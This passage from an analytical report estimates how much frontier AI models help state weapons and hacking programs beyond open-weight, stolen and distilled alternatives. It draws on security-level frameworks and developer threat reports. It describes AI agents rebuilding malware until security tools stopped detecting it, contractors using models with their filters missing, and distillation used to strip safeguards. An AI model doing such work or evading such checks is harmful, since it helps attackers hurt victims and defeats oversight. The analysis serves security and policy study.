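The program also needs engineers. CAISI had to reproduce the scores published by the developer, Z.ai, to check its setup of GLM-5.2, and the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a special prompt from Z.ai. AISI and CAISI could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how it had to be hosted. Both are specialist institutes, so a program with two or three capable engineers might get noticeably less out of the same weights. The program would also have to build the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task, and prepare any data for further training.

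In return, nobody outside the program can read its questions, close its account or withdraw the model. If the virologists in Anthropic's September report had used an open model on their own servers, Anthropic would not have seen their questions. The program can also train the model on secret results inside its own network. For example, a model trained on Biopreparat's files could have given staff access to a colleague's experience, if the security officers had allowed it.

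A state with the chips and staff to run an open model from six months ago may already get more help from it with openly dangerous requests than from a better product that refuses them. It would not get more help from the open model than from stolen weights of the better one.

### Which governments have a model of their own

Only the United States has companies at the frontier in all these comparisons. China has several companies some months behind the frontier, and some of their progress may come from distillation. France's Mistral and Russian companies such as Sber and Yandex also build language models, but none of these models is among the leaders in the CAISI and AISI tests. Every other government with a weapons or cyber program has to use foreign models or do without, and those with few chips or engineers may struggle to run even open-weight models.

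China's best models have mostly been open, which reduces its advantage over other countries. In Epoch's May data, Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download, scored 151.6, slightly above the 150.2 of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max. The Chinese government can still ask a domestic company to adapt a model or supply an unreleased one, an option that foreign governments downloading the same weights don't have.

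### What a lead of several months is worth

Suppose a model makes a program s times as fast, and an equally good open model arrives L months later. A program that uses the first model finishes earlier by

L × (1 − 1/s)

months, provided the project would otherwise outlast the wait. With a lag of eight months and a doubling of speed, it saves four months. If the model makes the program four times as fast it saves six, and it can never save more than eight. That is little for a weapons program that takes a decade.

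The time limit applies to the lead a state gains by stealing a single model. A state with continuing access to each new frontier model stays eight months ahead for as long as the access lasts. The limit also assumes that the open model catches up at the program's bottleneck. Kimi K3 was near parity with the frontier in general capability, but using that to date its catch-up on ExploitBench would have given the wrong date.

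The formula also leaves out what happens to the other side in the meantime. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. The defenders had about five months before a comparable open model appeared. If a hostile state had stolen Mythos Preview on the first day, it would have saved those five months and eliminated the defenders' head start, because both would have been searching for the same flaws at the same time. An intruder who gets into a network can often stay there after the owner fixes the flaw that let them in.

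Even five months may not be enough, because defenders have to get a fix to users as well as write it. In Ament, Edelman and colleagues' *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, after Mozilla had published a fix but before users received it. In biology, defenses such as vaccine production take years to build, so an eight-month lead helps defenders less.

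All these lags are also measured from models that outsiders could test. Rosen and Covino point out that companies usually deploy their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them, so a developer's best model is often better than any in the comparisons. If a company uses a model for three months before release and open models match it seven months after release, someone who steals it on the first day is ten months ahead of open models. On ExploitBench in July, the public Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by 17 points, but Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to a small group, led GLM-5.2 by 36. For a state able to steal weights, the larger gap is the relevant one. Chinese companies presumably hold back models too, so a Chinese state program may have a better alternative than any foreign tester has seen.

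## Can stolen or copied models count as an alternative?

Theft is potentially the strongest of the four alternatives, because a state that steals a frontier model's weights gets the same model without the refusals or the monitoring. But it counts as an alternative to a developer's model only if the weights were stolen from someone else. Anything a weapons program achieves with a stolen copy of Claude is uplift from Claude, so Anthropic cannot subtract it from what Claude adds, though a rival developer could subtract it from what its own model adds.

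### A circular argument

A developer might argue that misuse of its product by states matters little because a capable state could steal the weights anyway, and that theft matters little because the model would not help a state much. If the model would not help much only because the state could already have a stolen copy, the two arguments are circular and neither has any evidence behind it.

A small calculation shows what each claim contributes. Let u be the harm that unrestricted help from the model would add for some program, measured against everything the program could get from other sources. The program steals the weights with probability q, and gets the same help through the product with probability r. If the two are independent, the model adds an expected

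u × [1 − (1 − q)(1 − r)]

With u at 20 units and both probabilities at one half, the added harm is 15 units. If theft is certain, the added harm is the full 20, because filters on the product can't stop a state that has stolen the weights. To show that the harm is small, the developer has to show that u is small, using tests of the model and evidence about alternatives it did not supply, and it then no longer needs the claim about theft.

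The two claims are also hard to believe together. A government has a limited number of first-rate hacking teams, and it would use them on an AI company only if it expected the weights to be worth the effort. It might want the weights for its own industry, or it might misjudge their value, but a developer that expects a state to use its best teams to steal a model should be less confident that the model would add nothing to that state's weapons and cyber programs.

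Anthropic's 2025 policy avoided this circular reasoning. It excluded state thieves because it expected low uplift, and it required tests to confirm this. Anthropic also left a margin in its capability tests in case someone stole the model in the following months and improved it. The margin matters because a thief keeps the copy, so a finding of low uplift has to hold as training and tools improve. Anthropic conceded that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

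### RAND's five security levels

A state's chance of stealing a model depends on the developer's security and on how hard the state tries. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard reference, draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from hacking to bribery to armed break-ins, and defines five security levels by the kinds of attackers each should stop.

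| Level | Attacks it should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professionals; capable groups making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, rich terrorist organizations, corporate spies, disgruntled employees |
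| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers | The same top states, when they want something badly |

The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, distinguish between types of operation more than between countries. The leading states can mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-type ones. A developer at SL4 might therefore keep a state out for years and then lose its weights when that state makes them a priority.

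In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Except for copies serving customers, the weights would have to be kept on a completely isolated network behind eight independent layers of security. Even people with approved access could not carry much data out of the room. RAND's experts largely agreed about the lowest levels but were deeply divided about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state.

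*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's lead author, Nevo, states that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against such operations. Nevo estimates that building secure data centers at full scale would cost tens of billions of dollars. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for SL5 facilities that would also have limited connectivity and fixed software. Those restrictions are awkward for a company that serves customers online and updates its models every few months.

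Work toward SL5 has started. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. According to *Lisa Thiergart*, the Foresight Institute's profile of the task force's director, the group wants frontier companies to be protected against state attacks by 2028.

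### What level have developers reached?

Developers do not publish enough for outsiders to be sure how well their models are protected. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) estimates that frontier companies are at roughly SL3, a security level that is supposed to stop criminals. Rosen and Covino rate their security lower and consider most of these companies vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states. On either view, a determined state has a good chance of stealing a model.

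Nevo also criticizes the security commitments companies had made by 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no specific security measures or benchmarks for models at its comparable threshold. He blames competition and the fact that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone compromises its model.

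For novel weapons and automated research, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security roughly equal to RAND's SL4. But SL4 does not stop top-priority operations by top-tier states, which the recommendation on automated research is meant to cover. Anthropic adds that the requirement should be based on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, which could raise it above SL4.

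According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic had begun two ambitious security research projects by April 2026 and aims for a major hardening of its systems by July 2027. The company says it may "at some point in the future" be a target of the world's best-resourced attackers, but it may already be one. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and that the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by top states.

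For the same reason, a lack of known thefts by states is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, but these were public leaks, not state operations. The Next Web reports that in a 2026 incident at Anthropic, a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it from an outside tip, but by then the route had been open for weeks. A state that can get a contractor's access to a model might not need to steal it.

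### The insider exclusion

In May 2025, Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections to a model and widened the exclusion of insiders to cover "sophisticated" ones as well as those working for a state.

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has continuing access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with the right permissions qualifies, regardless of skill. The standard still covers employees without such access, who are the least able to steal a model.

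For weapons, Anthropic's reason was that few employees could steal the weights and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to mass misuse. For AI that automates AI research, its reason was that it was worried about the AI systems themselves sabotaging the company's work from inside, which generally does not involve stolen weights. Neither reason offers much reassurance about a weapons program, which needs only one person to steal the weights.

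The change also makes ASL-3 easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. A key goal of SL3 is to reduce the risk from insiders, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger. A company could meet the revised ASL-3 but fall short of SL3 on insider risk.

A critic publicly disputed whether Anthropic met even the revised standard, arguing that cloud companies hosting Claude have staff and executives who could get at the weights, and that these people are outsiders with interests of their own. If they count as corporate spies, the standard covers them and Anthropic may not meet it, but if they count as sophisticated insiders, whom the standard excludes, the exclusion is much wider than most readers would guess. An Anthropic employee replied that, as he understood it, the standard covers partners' staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorized access to the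 weights, and that the company is highly protected against them. He added that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners. The critic doubted that the protection was that good, and the exchange ended there.

### What a stolen copy is worth

RAND lists only two things a thief needs to run stolen weights: computing power and the model's architecture (its basic design), which is easier to steal than the weights. It put the computing cost in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Single answers are therefore cheap, but a program running thousands of copies at once still needs many chips, which even the most capable thieves do not always have. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, according to estimates RAND cites, but has poor access to advanced chips. It might steal a model and be able to run only a few copies.

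A thief who steals a model and has enough chips to run it gets more than the public does. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ in the filters around them. Stealing Fable 5's weights would therefore also give the thief Mythos 5. A test of how much Fable 5 helps with its filters on is weak evidence of what that thief would gain.

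Stolen models also become outdated. If a state steals one in every three models a developer releases, its best copy is one or two generations old most of the time, and access to the current model could still add a good deal. Occasional theft is therefore a poor substitute for continuous access. A state could partly make up for this by also stealing research ideas, which can improve its later models if it has the computing power to train them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that ideas are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some can leak in a brief conversation.

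A state that steals a model also risks getting caught. The developer cannot recall the weights, but it can close the route the thief used and warn likely victims, and its government can retaliate. A state that fears this may avoid using the copy in operations where someone might recognize it. Using the developer's model through an account under a false name is much less risky, though the developer can see what the user types.

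### Stealing from a competitor

If a state can steal an equally good model from company B, company A's model may add little for that state. Company A can legitimately make this comparison if B's model is as good as A's at the program's bottleneck and the state could actually steal it. But the state gets the same help either way, and the responsibility for it moves to B. If B reasons the same way about A, both can neglect their security.

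Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards if a competitor passed one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's added contribution to the risk would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government. Better security at one company does little to stop a state that can turn to another company's model.

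### Copying a model by questioning it

Distillation needs only a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, not a break-in, and it is legitimate when that model's owner agrees. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped requiring protection against distillation under its basic security standard, because the models covered by that standard had not reached dangerous thresholds. By 2026 distillation had become a major concern.

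In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of copying Claude covertly since February. It attributed the campaigns to them with high confidence, and said that they had got around its ban on use from China through networks of fake accounts. It gave figures for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
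| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime, which allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which allegedly set up a shell company to resell access to American models and collect the exchanges. Besides Anthropic, OpenAI has raised the issue since early 2025, and Google published a report on it in 2026.

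These are a competitor's accusations, and the volumes only roughly indicate how much each company copied. Some accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Some of Moonshot's traffic came from its own customers, whose requests it passed to Claude without telling them.

That last practice affects what counts as an alternative. Anthropic describes a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who asked Moonshot's Kimi to analyze surveillance footage of one person. Another user was working with data from an agency tied to Russia's defense ministry and thought he was using DeepSeek. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded the requests to Claude. An analyst would have counted Kimi and DeepSeek as these users' alternatives to Claude, even though Claude was processing their requests.

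### How much ability carries over?

According to Anthropic's experiments, distillation can greatly improve a model's coding, reasoning and ability to work through long tasks, with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. The resulting model lacks the original's safeguards and can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the exchanges contained little about either, because general reasoning ability carries over to other subjects. Anthropic did not publish the size of these effects and has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, but the mechanism is plausible.

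Government tests suggest that much of a model's ability does not carry over to copies, or had not by mid-2026. Kimi K3, for example, came close to the best American models at general tasks but stayed far behind them at exploiting software flaws. One possible reason is that copying works best for abilities that are easy to draw out of the stronger model. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which its staff considered less well guarded, and got at least some of what it wanted.

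Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query, so a state that wants a company's best unreleased model still has to steal it. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it had not opened to the public.

It is unknown how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from copying, because nobody outside these companies can compare it with the same model trained without the copied material. The companies also have strong researchers of their own. Besides copying Claude's answers, Alibaba had Claude help build training systems and research new model designs, and a count of copied exchanges would not include that dependence.

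Suppose a program's expected harm is 10 units without AI and 16 with a domestic model built independently. The state's actual domestic model, which copied an American one, raises the harm to 22, and using the American model as well raises it to 24. The American developer can truthfully report that its model adds 2 units to what the state already has. But copying that model had already added 6 units, the difference between 16 and 22, so the developer's work has added 8 in total.

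Which figure to use depends on the decision. If the domestic model is already running on the state's computers, withholding the next American model will not remove those 6 units, so 22 is the right starting point for judging what the next release adds. That figure should not be used to claim that the developer's work as a whole has done little for the state.

Anthropic strengthened its detection of distillation when it launched Fable 5 and has since added other barriers. If these measures work, Chinese models that relied on copying should fall further behind, and Anthropic's models will add more to a Chinese state program than they did before.

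## Why do states with their own models still use foreign ones?

Chinese companies build models that trail the American frontier by some months, and anyone in Russia can download most of them. Government-linked users in both countries still used Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in 2025 and 2026, even though the American developers could read their requests. This suggests that the alternatives were not as good.

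Nearly everything the public knows about this use comes from threat reports, in which developers describe misuse they have found and stopped.

### How developers make threat reports

An investigation typically begins when an automated filter flags a request or an outside group sends a tip. Investigators look for other accounts that share infrastructure or working habits, judge who is behind them, ban the accounts, and pass what they learned to governments and other companies. The developer then decides which cases to publish. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and the company describes the cases in it as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse.

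Careless users are easier to catch. One of the Chinese users in that report disclosed that they were a state information security officer, which a better-trained officer would not have done. Some people also reach Claude through services that keep no record of conversations, so investigators have little to read. The best state units may be missing from the reports because they hide well or because they don't use Claude, and the developer can't tell which.

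Attribution is uncertain too. Anthropic had only low confidence that the people trying to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria were contractors for Chinese state security rather than part of the security service itself. Later accounts tend to leave out such doubts. Basu (2026) wrote in *Anthropic report* that models were helping "U.S. adversaries" develop kamikaze drones, although Anthropic had concluded that the Russian drone team was probably freelance.

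The reports also don't show how common such use is. Anthropic gave no overall figures for misuse, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). Companies publish these findings voluntarily. In the same article, David Agranovich, a former Russia director at the US National Security Council who now works at Google, warns that companies will stop sharing them if nobody rewards or requires it.

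The biggest gap in a developer's records is what people do with other models. If a hacking unit does 95 percent of its AI work on its own servers and 5 percent with Claude, Anthropic can see only the 5 percent. Anthropic's records also include requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded from their customers. Those customers had not chosen Claude, so the requests are not evidence that they preferred it.

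### Espionage

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, every class of attacker it investigated had adopted this way of working.

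The most capable state group in the September report appears to be Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies consider part of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Anthropic wrote that its attribution was consistent with public reporting on the group. According to Martin, Microsoft had already linked part of the same activity, which targeted hotel guests, to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. The two companies had different evidence, but Anthropic knew Microsoft's conclusion when it published its own.

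Anthropic found more than 20 organizations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and they included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and defense companies. Not all of them suffered a break-in, but the group did steal a great deal:

- email from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute
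- the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components
- a complete software kit for a drone vision system, which the group then spent several days taking apart to learn about the product and its suppliers
- more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency

AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did much of the work. They prepared the infrastructure, sent deceptive emails, sorted stolen data and watched for signs that security products had detected the group's tools. If a tool was detected, the agents rebuilt it until it no longer was. People intervened mainly to refine the agents' instructions, but they still made each targeting decision.

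A group in the Chinese city of Changsha is harder to classify. Anthropic called its work a sustained espionage operation, but two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about fifty organizations. It had thirteen agents collecting public material on a schedule, including US military documents, and one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. It took citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency, but its members worked hands-on only against Chinese victims. A foreign intelligence service would have little reason to work that way. The students may have been contractors with a side business, or practicing and hoping to sell what they found.

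### Weapons work

Five of Anthropic's six cases involving conventional weapons came from China or Russia:

| Project | Likely user | Work done with Claude | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-torpedo system, China | Someone associated with a defense manufacturer | Specification, a proposal of more than 200 pages, parts of the control software | Many drafts, aimed at winning approval for the Chinese navy |
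| Electronic warfare, China | Defense researcher linked to military research institutions | About 16 software modules for planning attacks on radars and air defenses | Twelve versions, with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan |
| Intelligence on microwave weapons, China | Editor of an internal defense publication, leading a team of three | Research on foreign weapons and their suppliers from public sources | Briefings intended for senior leaders |
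| Drone swarm, Russia | Small freelance team, which claimed state funding | Most of the core software | Simulated flights; code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| Procurement, Russia | Procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Finding suppliers, writing tenders, concealing the final buyer | At least one order described as shipped |

Anthropic says the users in the weapons-building projects already had expertise in the hardware and access to it, and Claude provided software labor. Claude also wrote and reviewed documents. The user writing the anti-torpedo proposal had Claude criticize each draft as a hostile expert would, then used the criticism to improve the next one. Anthropic says this shortened the work but does not say by how much. If the bottleneck is testing at sea, finishing the proposal sooner makes little difference to when a ship carries the system.

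The electronic warfare researcher is the most useful case for judging alternatives, because the researcher is known to have had one. The researcher ran a private model on an internal network but still used Claude to build software that connected to it. This fits the idea that two models can be complements, with the model that is better at programming writing the code and the private model handling work that must stay internal. A ban can therefore achieve less, since the finished software can keep working with the private model. Anthropic learned of that model only because the researcher used it in a project with Claude. Other users in the report may have had private models that Anthropic never saw.

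### What Google and OpenAI found

Google can observe some things that Anthropic can't. The May issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Google's investigations of break-ins at other organizations as well as on misuse of Gemini, so it can include attacks that didn't involve a Google model. For example, groups with suspected ties to Russia attacked Ukrainian organizations with malware containing large amounts of filler code that a language model had evidently written. Google could tell this from the code but couldn't necessarily identify the model, so the groups may have used an open one.

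The Chinese cases in the same issue include APT27, a long-established hacking group that used Gemini to speed up work on software for managing a network that probably hides where attacks come from. Another suspected Chinese group used autonomous hacking tools against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform. Google also saw attackers combine Claude with an add-on containing more than 85,000 past cases of software flaws from a Chinese bug-reporting site. An add-on like this lets a program use its own knowledge to make a foreign model more useful.

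Google found that attackers most often used language models for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else did. In February, it had called the models essential tools for government-backed groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which used them for technical research, choosing targets and writing deceptive emails. By November, it was describing a shift from simple questions to autonomous systems made up of several agents.

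OpenAI's published cases from the two countries mostly concern covert propaganda, not weapons development or hacking, but they help explain why people choose a foreign model because much of the work was ordinary. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to format worksheets and polish work reports as well as to write posts and automate logins. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports on other covert operations.

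The Russian cases are similar. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an elaborate fake think tank that seems to have reached few people. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in October the company exposed a Russian research center in Latin America whose published work came largely from local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for. Without ChatGPT, the center would still have produced most of its research.

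Users also mix models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives two examples. A probable Russian propaganda operation had ChatGPT write instructions for other companies' video generators, and a set of Chinese-language accounts wanted help with phishing and malware. A state group that appears in one developer's report has not necessarily chosen that developer's models over others.

### From use to uplift

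A state that uses a foreign model when others are available presumably finds it better, cheaper or more convenient for some task, so the model adds something. Its use does not show that the operation would have failed without it. That is hard to believe of Midnight Blizzard, which broke into nine US federal agencies in 2020 through a tampered software update, years before it had a language model to help.

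Anthropic defines uplift in its hacking cases as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have without it, and tries to judge it by speed, scale and depth. The argument about alternatives depends instead on a comparison with models such as DeepSeek's.

Take the rebuilding of detected tools, with invented numbers. Suppose defenders need d days to recognize a new tool, and the attackers need r days to replace it. The attackers then have a working tool for a fraction d / (d + r) of the time. With d at ten days:

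| Who rebuilds the tool | Days to rebuild | Share of time with a working tool |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 50% |
| People with an open-weight model | 2 | 83% |
| People with the foreign model | 1 | 91% |

AI as a whole adds 41 percentage points, but the foreign model adds only 8 to what the open one already provides. An investigator who watches the group work with Claude sees the bottom row and can guess the top one from the group's history. Calculating the marginal uplift requires the middle row, the result with the open model, which Claude's logs don't show. If the open model couldn't do the job at all, the foreign model would account for all 41 points. In 2026, open models came close to the frontier in ordinary programming but fell further behind on long hacking tasks, and this work has elements of both.

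What the users gave up is a better clue. A group that gives up money, effort or secrecy to use a foreign model must expect the model to be worth at least that much more than its next best option. Asking a routine question from a stolen account takes almost no sacrifice, so the minimum expected benefit is also close to zero. Midnight Blizzard's sacrifice should have been large, because it let Anthropic, an American company, see its targets, its tools and what it had stolen, and Anthropic shared intelligence from its investigations with authorities. A careful intelligence service would accept that exposure only if it expected a substantial gain.

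But the operators may not have weighed the risks carefully. They may have thought their accounts were anonymous, or cared more about this month's results than about a risk to the service as a whole. Their choice reflects the harm they expected, which could have been far less than the harm they suffered.

### Other reasons to use a foreign model

**Habit** may be one reason. Claude and ChatGPT are familiar to programmers, and a hacker who learned on one may keep using it at work. This could explain much of the polishing and formatting in OpenAI's cases. It is a less likely explanation where users had to maintain disguised connections and false accounts, because people rarely keep up a habit that takes so much effort.

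Contractors may use foreign models even when the ministry that hires them has a domestic one. Much of this work happens outside government offices, as it did with the students in Changsha, the Russian drone team and several Chinese surveillance contractors. But government offices use foreign models too. A local Chinese state security bureau used Claude for daily reports on dissidents and wrote a manual for the process, which suggests that the bureau had adopted the tool rather than just tolerated one employee's preference.

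Free or stolen access may make a foreign model attractive even if it is no better than an open model the program could run itself, because someone else pays to run it. Google describes a trade in anonymous access to premium models, in which attackers keep creating accounts to use up free trials. Criminals also steal access from paying customers. A program that gets a foreign model this way spends almost nothing on chips, which are scarce in China and scarcer in Russia. The benefit is still marginal uplift, but it comes from computing power and would shrink if chips became easier to get.

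An attacker may want to look like any other customer. Anthropic notes that when criminals use stolen access, the activity appears to come from the rightful owner of that access. A state might also prefer a widely used American tool because the traces it leaves don't point to a particular country. These methods hide an attacker from the victim's investigators better than from the developer, who can compare accounts and read what they contain.

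**The work may be low-stakes.** A weapons institute may allow foreign AI for unclassified work and keep everything important on its own machines. Briefings on foreign weapons that draw only on public sources could qualify. The anti-torpedo specification probably wouldn't, unless the institute's rules are very loose or its employees ignore them. If most foreign use is low-stakes, we can learn little from the reports about the core of these programs, where uplift would matter most.

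These explanations can all be true at once, even of one group. They also mean that a group's use of a foreign model is weak evidence that it gains much from it. Google's researchers think people can assume that every attacker uses AI in some form (Woollacott, 2026, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that a group would use a foreign model if it gained a lot, and an 80 percent chance if it gained little. An analyst who began at even odds that the group gains a lot should move only to 54 percent on learning that it uses one (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)).

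### What happens after a ban

Behavior that costs something is more revealing. Suppose 70 percent of groups that gain a lot would go to considerable trouble to come back after a ban, against 20 percent of those that gain little. Seeing a group come back would then take the same analyst from even odds to 78 percent. The explanations also differ in what they predict:

| Main reason for using the foreign model | Likely behavior after a ban |
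|---|---|
| Much better at an important task | Returns repeatedly, even as this gets harder; works more slowly while locked out |
| Cheap or free | Moves to whichever model is cheapest |
| Habit | Switches to a domestic model and soon works at the old pace |
| Contractor's preference | The contractor returns or changes tools; the agency barely notices |
| Blending in | Moves to another popular foreign model, strong or weak |
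| Low stakes | Uses whatever is at hand, or does the task manually |

The limited published evidence points toward a real preference for foreign models. The operator of the platform that served military-linked virologists was back on Claude within days of a ban, and OpenAI caught a probable Russian propaganda operation returning after an earlier disruption. However, the virologists fell back on a competitor's model for some requests, which suggests they had an acceptable substitute for those. The most useful evidence would be what Midnight Blizzard did after losing its accounts, but Anthropic did not describe it.

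A group's return after a ban is good evidence that it values the model only if returning is difficult. If a reseller can supply a new account in an hour, even a user who places little value on the model will come back. The provider also can't distinguish a group that returns undetected under a new identity from one that has left.

Companies that investigate break-ins could help measure what a foreign model adds, because they see a group's attacks whatever model it uses. Suppose a group carries out 20 intrusions a month before a ban and 14 afterward, while similar groups that kept their access fall from 20 to 18. The ban would then seem to account for four of the six fewer intrusions. That would probably overstate the model's contribution, because a developer that bans a group also warns victims and shares signs of the group's tools, which would slow the group even if it kept its access. A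 fairer test would be whether the group recovers once it has new tools but still no access to the foreign model.

Investigators could also compare the tasks a group gives to each model. A group that gives routine work to a domestic model and its hardest problems to Claude probably gets something from Claude that it can't get from domestic models. A group that does the opposite is more likely saving money or effort. The electronic warfare researcher seems closer to the first pattern, but Anthropic did not publish what the private model was or how well it performed.

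### Mostly weaker models

The September cases provide little evidence of what the strongest models would add. The users had Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Except for one attempt at illicit distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models in these cases. It attributes this to safeguards that greatly reduce how much those models will help an attacker. Mythos was also unavailable to the general public, and attackers who did use either model may have escaped notice.

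State-linked users therefore preferred even a weaker class of model to what they could run themselves, at least for some work. In CAISI's July hacking tests, Opus 4.8 had a much smaller lead over the open-weight GLM-5.2 than Mythos Preview did. If that smaller lead was enough to attract them, a state that stole the weights of a Mythos model could gain considerably more than any group in the report did. If they came for convenience or free computing power, the larger lead might matter less to them, and they would have less reason to try to steal the weights.

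## Which less advanced state programs gain most?

State programs of middling capability may gain most from an American model. China and Russia have more alternatives to one than most governments do, and a government with no laboratory and no hackers can do little with a model's help. As a program grows, it can usually make more use of advice but has fewer gaps for the advice to fill.

### Why the middle might gain most

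Let c be a program's capacity, from 0 for a program with no staff or equipment to 1 for a program with everything it needs. The program lacks 1 − c. If it can turn a share c of good advice into results, its gain is proportional to

c × (1 − c)

The value is 0.09 for a weak program at 0.1, 0.25 for a mid-level program at 0.5, and 0.09 for a strong program at 0.9.

The peak shifts toward more capable programs when the work depends more on the program's own capacity. If the gain is cᵃ × (1 − c), where c is the program's capacity and a is how strongly the work depends on it, the peak is at c = a / (a + 1). A missile needs workshops, materials and somewhere to test it, so a might be 2, which puts the peak at 0.67. In hacking, an AI agent can do much of the work itself. If a is one half, the peak is at 0.33, and if the agent needed nothing from the program, the weakest program would gain most.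 The hypothesis therefore predicts that different programs will gain most in weapons and in cyber, and that weaker programs will gain more as agents need less supervision.

A single number for capacity is a simplification, because a program can have good equipment but few specialists. The program that gains most has everything it needs except what the model supplies. Iraq's biological weapons program had a state budget but was short of specialists, so it was closer to this case than its size suggests.

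Nobody has given the same model to weak, middling and strong programs and compared the results. Threat reports can't show which programs gain most either, because they cover only the users a developer caught and chose to write about. They can still show whether programs with some equipment but few experts used a model to make up for the missing expertise.

### A missile team short of engineers

Anthropic found a team in northern Yemen working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. The team had rocket hardware and knew how to work with it, but used Claude to write the guidance software. That work would otherwise have taken a team of software engineers, according to Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026). The team ran several copies of Claude at once,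 with one writing code, another doing research and another checking the code.

The team test-fired a guided rocket, and the test seems to have failed, because within hours the team was asking Claude what had gone wrong. The case fits the hypothesis well, since a group with nothing to launch could not have used the answer, and a group with its own guidance specialists would have had less need to ask. However, Anthropic has no evidence that the team fielded a working weapon, and the long-range missile may never have got beyond software.

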